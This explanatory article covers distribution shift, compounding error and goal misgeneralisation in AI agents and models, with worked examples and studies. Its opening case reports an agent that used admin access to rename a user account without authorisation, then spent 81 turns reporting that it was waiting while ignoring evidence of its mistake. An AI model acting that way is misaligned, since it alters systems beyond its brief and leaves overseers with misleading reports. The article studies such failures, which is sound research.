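# Unexpected behaviour and accumulating errors in deployed AI systems

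## What are distribution shift and compounding error?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or conditions a machine-learning model was trained on and those it encounters in use. Compounding error is the fall in the chance of overall success when a task has many steps that can each go wrong. Statisticians have long studied shift in models that give a single answer to each input, such as a diagnosis or an image label. Compounding matters most for agents, in which a language model works through a long task by acting, looking at the result and acting again. Both problems can affect an agent at once, even without an attacker or a broken component.

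### A run in a simulated company

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built an imaginary software firm to test agents on office work. The firm has a code host, file store, project tracker and chat, where language models play the agent's colleagues based on written profiles. In one task, the agent must ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server.

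Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, retell one attempt at this task from the released log. The agent had an administrator's login to the chat. It opened the page for managing users and renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and ended with nothing copied, no server running and the account still under its new name. (Xu and colleagues mention what may be the same episode, though in their version the agent renames another user.)

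It is hard to identify a single step that ruined this run. Nothing in the task authorised the renaming, which changed the user directory, but the agent could still have found the real Alex Turner a moment later. People often message the wrong person and correct the mistake at the next reply, and waiting is the right thing to do after asking a question. But at each step the agent assumed that the previous one was sound. Once it had recorded that it had asked Alex, waiting was the sensible next step given that record, each of the 81 times it waited. According to Wang and colleagues, two of the results returned to the agent contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent did not respond to it.

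The length of the run is also a poor guide to its consequences. Only two of the 98 actions changed anything outside the agent: the new name and the misdirected message. The models that Xu and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the episode illustrates a mechanism but is weak evidence of how often current agents do such things.

### The parts of a run

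An agent is a model that pursues a task by choosing actions, seeing their results and choosing again. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and determines when it stops. Wang and colleagues count the harness as part of the agent, while *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the two as separate. Separating them is useful because a bad outcome can start with either one. In the Turner run, the model chose to rename the account, and the harness kept calling the model through 81 turns in which nothing changed.

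A step is one action together with its result, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in a run. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, who call a step a turn, write the trajectory as

τ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T)

where x is the instruction, aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is what the environment returns, and T is the number of steps. The model chooses each action from the history so far:

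sₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

A false statement that enters the history at step 17 is still part of the input at step 18 and at step 60, unless the harness trims it or the agent corrects it. Wang and colleagues use the agent's "belief" that it had asked Alex to refer to a false statement of this kind in its history.

Engineers who work on dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure is the system not delivering what it should. Wang and colleagues identify the fault in the Turner run as the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. Two errors followed. The company's records contained a false name, and the agent's history misstated whom it had asked. The failure was the missing repository and server.

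Many errors never get that far. An agent that mistypes a command, reads the terminal's error message and retypes the command has recovered. A run can also reach its goal and still fail. Wang and colleagues describe a task by its required outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent is authorised to take, and its budget. If the wrong colleague had replied with the repository's location, the agent would have finished the job but still breached its brief by altering the user directory.

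Compounding error, as the term is used here, requires only that each step can go wrong. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, regardless of what happened at the others, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Error amplification is the stronger claim that errors grow in number or severity as they pass through later steps or other agents. The errors in the Turner run were not independent, since a single bad decision led to a false directory entry, a misdirected question and a long stretch of useless waiting.

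### Distribution shift

One common reason a model chooses badly is that it learned under conditions different from those in which it is used. Training conditions are the examples, instructions, tools and surroundings from which a model learns, and deployment conditions are the ones it meets when people use it. A good test score shows how a model does on inputs like those in the test, which often come from the same source as the training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the problem in its definition of reliability, which requires a model to perform accurately and consistently "especially under challenging conditions like distribution shifts".

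The standard classification starts from probabilities. Let X stand for the input and Y for the correct answer. The data then follow a joint distribution, P(X,Y), which says how often each pairing of input and answer turns up. One can factor it in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that uses recordings of coughs. Once it is released as a phone app, people record their coughs on phone microphones, and the recordings no longer resemble those in the training set.

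In label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(Y), changes, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a disease whose symptoms stay constant while its prevalence changes. Such a shift can make a model unreliable. Suppose 90% of infected people cough and 10% of healthy people do. If half the people in the training data are infected, a cough means infection nine times out of ten. If only one person in a hundred is infected where the model is deployed, a cough means infection about one time in twelve. A model that learned to treat a cough as a sign of infection is now usually wrong when it predicts infection.

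In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input, changes. The same paper gives the example of a program that sorts articles into local and world news. If a newspaper in another city uses the program, the articles can be identical but "local" means something else. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, says this may be the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what the model was trained to learn.

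The distinction between covariate and label shift is less firm than the algebra suggests. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* points out that it depends mostly on the assumed direction of causation. Disease causes symptoms, so it is natural to assume label shift, where the symptoms of each condition stay fixed and prevalence varies. All the kinds of shift can also occur together, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, takes in sicker patients and adopts a revised definition of the disease.

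### How an agent produces its own shift

A cough model's mistake on one patient does not affect its input for the next, but an agent's mistake can carry over because its next input includes the consequences of its last action.

Li and colleagues describe the mechanism for agents that learn by imitation. Developers record a stronger model, the teacher, working through tasks, and train a weaker model, the student, to copy what the teacher did at each point. The student therefore learns only from histories produced by the teacher's actions, but in use it must respond to histories produced by its own. After its first real mistake, the student faces a history that the teacher may never have produced, so it may have no example of what to do. Another mistake becomes more likely, and that mistake takes the student further from anything in its training. This is covariate shift as described above,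 with the whole history as the input X. The agent's own actions cause the shift, without any change in the outside world.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) stresses that the shift covers the whole history, including the agent's earlier reasoning and actions as well as the state of the environment. If a coding agent breaks a file and then restores it perfectly, the code is the same as before, but the agent's input now contains a record of the failed attempt.

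Li and colleagues cite a classical result that, in the worst case, an imitator's errors grow with the square of the number of steps. A longer run gives the agent more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to affect. If an agent errs on average once in a thousand steps in familiar situations, and each error affects only one step, a run of 100 steps contains 0.1 wrong steps on average and a run of 200 contains 0.2. If the first error instead leaves the agent unable to recover, so that every later step is also wrong, the averages are about 4.9 and 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

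That bound is for an agent that never recovers from a mistake, and many agents do recover. The argument applies most directly to pure imitation. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which practises tasks and receives a reward for success, encounters the results of its own mistakes during training, so this gap is narrower for it. Its practice tasks and tools may still differ from those in deployment.

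An early mistake can also do lasting harm without any distribution shift. A deleted file stays deleted however familiar the situation is, and a false premise can mislead an agent that is reasoning normally. The Turner run contains a false premise, and it may also contain a shift. Its history was made up of dozens of near-identical reports of waiting, which is probably unlike most of what a model learns from, but the log alone isn't enough to tell whether that kept the agent stuck.

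### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Accidents that arise from the connections between steps predate AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of them in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his analysis of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that two properties make a system prone to such accidents.

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that the people in charge either cannot see the resulting chain of events or cannot immediately make sense of it. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. In his book, Perrow writes that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in the essay *when accidents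 are normal*).

In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow sorts familiar systems by the two properties. He calls a system linear when its parts affect each other only in the expected order.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Chemical plant, nuclear plant |

A dam can fail quickly and disastrously, but how it fails is easy to understand. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can replace an absent teacher or postpone a decision. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can spread to a place where nobody would expect it, and operators have little time to find it.

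Three Mile Island had both properties. By Perrow's account, four things went wrong. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a fault in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators did what they had been trained to do, which made matters worse, and more than half the core melted. Perrow calls this a system accident, to distinguish it from the far more common accidents in which a component simply breaks.

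Dulac and colleagues accept the two concepts but dispute parts of the theory. They hold that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, which is hard to reconcile with Perrow's example of the dam. They reject his conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable, which relies on his argument that safeguards add complexity. They also point out that an accident can happen without anything breaking, because working components can combine in unsafe ways. This last point applies well to software agents. In the Turner run, the administration page changed a name and the chat carried a message, as their designers intended.

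The run only partly matches Perrow's idea, though. It was complex in his sense, because the administrator's login connected user management to the unrelated task of asking a colleague a question. The coupling was tight inside the agent, where each output went straight into the next input with nobody in between, but loose in time, since anyone watching had many minutes to intervene. That slack would shrink if the same agent had faster tools, live customer accounts or other agents acting on its messages.

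How tightly a system is coupled also has to be established rather than assumed. Perrow listed software failures among the newer candidates for his theory. But the year-2000 date bug caused many scattered failures that did not spread, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought.

### Operational control

Operational control is the operators' ability to predict, limit, stop and reverse what a system does. Operators can have some of these abilities without the others, as in the Turner run. Someone who wrote the instruction "ask Alex Turner" would hardly have predicted that the agent would take his name. The limits on the agent were loose because its login gave it powers that the task did not need. Operators could easily have stopped it at any moment, but repeated reports about waiting for a colleague gave them little reason to try.

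Reversal is harder. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would erase its false record of having asked Alex but, as Wang and colleagues note, would leave the account renamed, because that change sits in a system outside the agent. The researchers who built the simulated company can reset all of it between runs. A real company would have to find the renamed account before changing it back, and the wrong colleague would already have read the message.

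## Why does a trained model behave unexpectedly when conditions change?

Training adjusts a model until its average error on a set of examples is low. Developers then test it on examples they held back at random from the same collection. A good score is weak evidence of which rule the model uses to get its answers, because two rules that agree on every test example can disagree on other inputs.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort the pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures made in the same way, and nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule.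 The trained network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

### A shortcut worked through

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in other conditions. Suppose a model must answer yes or no, with both answers equally common, and can use two features.

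| Feature the model follows | Accuracy in training and validation | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
| B | 95% | 50% |

A developer who compares features A and B on held-out training data will choose B, which is right only half the time in use. A larger validation set would only give a more precise estimate of B's 95% accuracy in training. Letting the model use both features doesn't help either. If their errors are independent, A and B disagree on 23% of training examples, and B is right in 83% of those disagreements, so the most accurate policy in training is to follow B every time. In use, they disagree half the time, and B is right in only 20% of those cases.

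Adding some data from the new conditions to the validation set can fail to reveal the problem, because B's average score drops below A's only when more than a third of the examples come from those conditions. A developer who scored the two conditions separately would see the problem much sooner.

Real cases follow the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information the doctor had that is not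 in the photograph, so the most accurate model on the training data has to use them. They would be missing if the classifier were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

Shortcuts in language models can be harder to spot. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to associate the grammar of a prompt with its subject. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts from Wikipedia, giving each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter version completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern borrowed from another subject. The 1-billion-parameter version fell from 93% to 42%, so the larger model was no more robust to the change.

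The researchers deliberately built in this shortcut. They also worded the sentences so neutrally that grammar was one of the few clues to the kind of fact wanted. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. Results were mixed for models they had not retrained. With sentence patterns from elsewhere, OLMo-2 7B's score for judging whether tweets were positive or negative fell from 85% to 48%, and GPT-4o's results were similar. Llama 4 Maverick's score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 84% to 81%.

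### A change in base rates

A model can also become unreliable without having learned a shortcut. Consider an alarm with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it goes off for 90% of true cases, and 90% specificity, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of the others. Its behaviour on 10,000 cases depends on how many are positive:

| | 10% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 100 |
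| Correct alerts | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts | 900 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 50% | about 8% |

This is label shift, as in the earlier cough example. The alarm's overall accuracy is 90% in both columns, so a dashboard that tracked only accuracy would show no change, even though the staff answering the alerts would find that most of them were false.

Anyone who knows the new base rate can easily recompute the probabilities or raise the alert threshold. But to make half the alerts correct again without missing more true cases, the alarm would need a specificity of about 99.1%, which may not be possible with its inputs.

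### Underspecification

In the example with features A and B, the shortcut gives the best training score, so every well-run training process should find it and produce a model that fails in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues identified a different problem, which they call underspecification, where a training process can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The behaviour of those models under other conditions can then depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that typically fixes the model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

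One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate that difference, but not β and D separately. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 per day with a D of 2 days. At the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values, and about 5% with the second. The forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happens to start.

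The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times, changing only the random seed. On the standard ImageNet test, the models' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on brightened images, so the seed mattered much more for some shifts than for others. Scores on the standard test did not clearly indicate which models would do best on the corrupted images. The team also trained ten copies of a system for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs, and their results varied more on a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test.

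*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) investigates the cause of such differences. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and their final training losses fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples that never combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. On questions that did combine them, the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

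Choosing models by pretraining loss would not have helped, since only 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well, about what a random draw would give. Yang and Park also trained a weak model to imitate a strong model's outputs. The two then agreed more often, but the weak model still scored 7% on the mixed questions after fine-tuning. It reached about 28% when they trained it to imitate the strong model's internal representation of the cities instead. The task is artificial and the models are tiny, though copying representations also worked in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The result suggests that two models can give nearly the same answers on familiar text and still differ in what they can learn from it.

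### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent in unfamiliar conditions may act incompetently, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game where an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, but in training it was always at the right-hand end, so running to the right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

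Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is far less than the one third needed in the example with features A and B. The coin is a perfectly reliable guide to reward, so any level with a misplaced coin favours following the coin over running to the right. Feature A is correct only 80% of the time, so B can fail on many examples and still be correct more often than A.

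The word "goal" here describes behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting but act consistently with some other goal, whether or not it represents a goal internally. The label can also oversimplify a model's behaviour. Even the CoinRun agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin had some influence on it.

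Shah and colleagues collected more examples, and the training feedback was correct in all of them. In one, an agent gathers apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. This matters for agents on long tasks because the later part of a long run can differ from anything in a short one.

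Language models can show the same pattern without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. It then replied "What's 6?" when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

A model that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that loses its abilities. Another of the researchers' agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and lost few points. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong route, the agent followed it skilfully and built up a large negative score, even though it could observe the penalties.

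A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports an agent that did learn to go for the coin, even though the coin was on the right in every rewarded level. The agent continued learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without reward information. Its developers therefore had to know what the new conditions looked like, but did not have to label them.

### A bound on error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the standard mathematical limit on how badly a model can do after a shift. They call the training conditions the source, S, and the new conditions the target, T. Leaving aside sampling error, for any model h from a family of possible models H,

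ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the model's error rates in the target and the source.
- ½ d_HΔH(S, T) measures how different the inputs are. For any two models in H, one can compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. This term is the largest such gap over all pairs of models.
- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single model in H can achieve.

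To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement in the target exceeds their disagreement in the source by at most the second term. In the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

If the family contains only rules A and B, the bound on B's error in use is the sum of three terms. The first is B's error in training, 0.05. The second is 0.27, because the two rules disagree on 23% of cases in training and 50% in use. The third is λ, which is 0.40 because the best single rule, A, is wrong 20% of the time in each setting. The bound is therefore 72%, while B's actual error in use is 50%, the same as random guessing.

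The bound is even harder to apply to realistic problems. Calculating λ requires correct answers from the new conditions, and with enough of those, one could measure the model's error directly. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ is usually intractable to compute and often makes the bound very loose. The second term doesn't require correct answers, but it compares all pairs of models in the family. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that this term reaches its maximum whenever the family can perfectly separate old inputs from new ones. Flexible neural networks can often do this, and the bound then permits an error of 100%.

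Estimating the second term from samples adds an allowance of 4√((2d ln 2m′ + ln(2/δ))/m′), where m′ is the number of unlabelled examples from each setting, d measures the complexity of the family, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a million examples from each setting and δ at 5%, the allowance is about 7 percentage points when d is 10. When d is a million, which is more realistic for a neural network, it is over 2,000 percentage points. The theorem is more useful as an explanation than as a numerical bound, because it makes precise the idea that training on the source cannot be expected to work when no single model does well in both settings.

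Rosenfeld and Garg get tighter limits on a model's error by making an extra assumption. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new inputs. They assume that if no simple critic can do both, the first model's error on the new inputs is low. Across 11 image datasets, the resulting bound held in about 99% of tests, though it differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. It held in only 75% of tests for a group of training methods that make old and new inputs look alike inside the network. The most accurate competing estimate was off by about 7 points in the main tests but understated the error in 70% of them.

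This bound is reliable only if its assumption holds, and Rosenfeld and Garg say that no bound is possible without an assumption. If the critic can use only features A and B, the method gives an upper bound of 32% on B's error in use, well below the true 50%. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that the bound may also be wrong if the critic is poorly optimised, because the critic then finds too little disagreement and makes the bound look tighter.

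### Facts the text does not contain

A model that works from text may lack a fact on which the right answer depends. Suppose an assistant is trained on requests from software developers, for whom "clear the database" almost always refers to a test copy. It is then deployed in an office where the same words usually refer to live customer records. The text is identical but the right response has changed, so this is concept shift if the text is the only input. If the input also included whether the database was a test copy or live, it would be covariate shift, because only the frequency of each case would have changed.

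*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes facts that were never in the text, such as the writer's intentions, from facts that are in the text but get lost when a model converts it into numbers. The usual correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new ones, cannot separate two cases that look the same in the model's representation.

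In one study, researchers tested GPT-4.1 on mathematics competition problems and on two sets of altered versions, one with superficial changes and one with changes to the logic. A standard corrected estimate overstated the model's performance on both altered sets, and by more on the set where the logic had changed.

Their method bounds this mistake by the product ρ C_Y C_D σ ν. The data determine σ, which measures how much of the model's loss the observed variables fail to predict, and ν, which measures how uneven the weights are. The other three factors describe the omitted variables. C_Y reflects how much they would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D reflects how much they would change the weights, and ρ reflects how closely those two effects are related. If any of these three is zero, the omission causes no mistake, so a missing fact matters only if it affects the model's errors and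 also becomes more or less common.

The weakness is that the analyst has to assume values for those three factors or estimate them by comparing richer and poorer representations of the text. In two experiments on real text, training against an assumed worst case improved results in the new conditions up to a point and then made them worse. The best value for the product of the three factors was about 0.8 in one experiment and 0.06 in the other, so there is no obvious default value.

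### Scale and broad pretraining

Many of these examples involve small models with narrow training. A model trained on much of the internet has probably encountered cows on beaches and recordings from cheap microphones, so conditions that would be new to a small model are familiar to it. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger image model pretrained on 300 million images. BiT scored 55.5% on pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, BiT scored 52.0% and ResNet-50 scored 25.9%. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger language models trained from different seeds make increasingly similar predictions late in training, while smaller models never do. A general model can also receive facts about its new setting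 in its prompt or from retrieved documents, which Yang and colleagues' survey classes as ways of adapting to a new domain.

This narrows the problem considerably but leaves several gaps. BiT's gains in average accuracy did not remove its sensitivity to arbitrary choices. Across 30 copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.09 points on the ordinary test but 1.9 on images with altered contrast. Fehlauer and colleagues measured convergence in next-word predictions, but Yang and Park's experiment suggests that models can agree closely on those and still generalise differently. Repeating such experiments on the largest models would mean pretraining each one many times, which is extremely expensive.

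Adding data also doesn't remove an association that holds throughout the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues made this point about images in 2020, and *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in training text produce confident errors that persist as language models grow. More pretraining cannot supply the current base rate of a disease or identify which database a user means, so someone has to provide that information when the model is used.

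Greater capability can make goal misgeneralisation worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions should reduce failures caused by incompetence, but if the scoring is systematically wrong, they also make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

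## How much do systems in use degrade under new conditions?

### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals run software that scans patients' records and warns staff of likely cases. One of the most widely used systems comes from Epic, which sells electronic health records. The system's first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so every hospital used the same formula.

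In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

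A different base rate can't explain that gap, because AUC compares patients with sepsis to patients without it and stays the same if only the proportions of the two groups change. The patients may have differed in other ways, or staff may have recorded their condition differently. Researchers also define sepsis in several ways, and a model developed under one definition and tested under another faces a form of concept shift.

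Results varied widely at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure. The formula was the same in every test, so the spread must come from differences between the hospitals and between the testers' methods. The model rescores each patient throughout a stay, so a team that counts only each patient's highest score can get a different AUC from the same records than a team that counts every score.

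Epic released a second version in November 2022, a set of decision trees trained on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. That is far better than 0.63, but Epic changed both the type of model and where it was trained, so local training may not explain all of the improvement. Performance varied a good deal between institutions, and staff still received many false alerts. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

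### When accuracy carries over

Results for image classifiers are more encouraging. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models on familiar data and on data from changed conditions, and found that models that were more accurate on the first were usually more accurate on the second. This held for photographs of everyday objects, satellite images, pictures from wildlife cameras and an artificial task of judging how an object is positioned. It also held across network designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. The relationship was tighter than existing theory, such as the bound in the previous section, would predict.

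Models can follow such a line and still lose accuracy. Suppose accuracy in the new conditions equals 1.2 times the old accuracy, minus 30 percentage points. A model that scores 80% on the old test then scores 66% in the new conditions, and one that scores 90% scores 78%. Both lose more than ten points, but a developer who picks the model with the higher score on the old test still gets the better model for the new conditions.

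Standard test scores can track accuracy under new conditions across models that range from poor to excellent, yet leave plenty of scatter among models with nearly equal scores. This may explain why standard scores were a poor guide to accuracy on corrupted images in D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiment, where the models were almost tied on the standard test. The standard test is therefore a reasonable way to choose between a weak model and a strong one, but not between models that score about the same.

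Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations in some datasets, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, and some of the artificial distortions in CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small pictures with added blur, noise and similar damage. They suggest a possible explanation based on a simplified model with Gaussian data, in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance (how much the features vary and how they vary together). The correlation can even become negative if models raise their scores on the original data by relying on a shortcut.

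### Changes in what users ask

A chatbot's conditions change whenever its users do. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies this with WildChat, a collection of a million real prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share in return for free access. The study uses only opening messages in English and divides them in three ways: into 12 successive periods, eight groups of users based on how early they started and how often they wrote, and nine locations, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

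The researchers then built 192 pairings of training conditions with different test conditions. Each pairing compared a model fine-tuned on prompts from the training conditions with a second model, the "oracle", fine-tuned on prompts that matched the test conditions. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They did this with three base models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. In all, they trained 81 mismatched models on 4.68 million prompts and tested them on 57,600.

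The main measure of shift, MAUVE, turns each prompt into a list of numbers, sorts similar prompts into clusters, and compares how common each cluster is in two collections. A score near 1 means the collections are alike, and one near 0 means they barely overlap. Pairs of random samples from WildChat averaged 0.96.

| What differed between training and test | Similarity (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost to the rival | Comparisons won |
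|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Across the three kinds of shift, the mismatched models lost an average of 73% of comparisons. This figure appears in the paper's abstract as a "73% average loss", which is easy to misread as a 73% fall in quality. A model can lose most comparisons even if its answers are only slightly worse.

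Time had a modest effect, with mismatched models losing 44% of comparisons and winning 37%, and the effect tended to grow as the gap between training and use lengthened. The results for user groups are harder to interpret because, by MAUVE, the groups resembled each other slightly more than the time periods did, yet the mismatched models lost about twice as often. MAUVE therefore tracked the losses over time but did not predict which kind of change would do more harm.

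Part of that difference may come from how the tests were designed. In the tests over time, the model with newer data was trained on everything up to the test month, including the earlier months used to train the other model. In the other tests, the two models were trained on data from different people. Heavy users also tended to reuse the same template, so training a model on their prompts may have exposed it to near-copies of the test questions. Language may explain some of the effect of location, since one of the Paris prompts that Seegmiller and Preum print is in French, despite the restriction to English.

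The larger model was no more robust. Qwen2.5-14B lost 89% of comparisons across user groups, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 88%. But all three base models are small and date from 2024, and the experiment measures how much worse a model does when it is fine-tuned on prompts from a different group of users than the one it serves. This matters to a company that adapts a small model to its first customers and then acquires different ones. It is much weaker evidence about the large general assistants that most people now use.

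### Games with unknown rules

Some tests are designed to be unlike anything in a model's training data. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in a series of game-like environments without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the test launched, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026).

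By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup.

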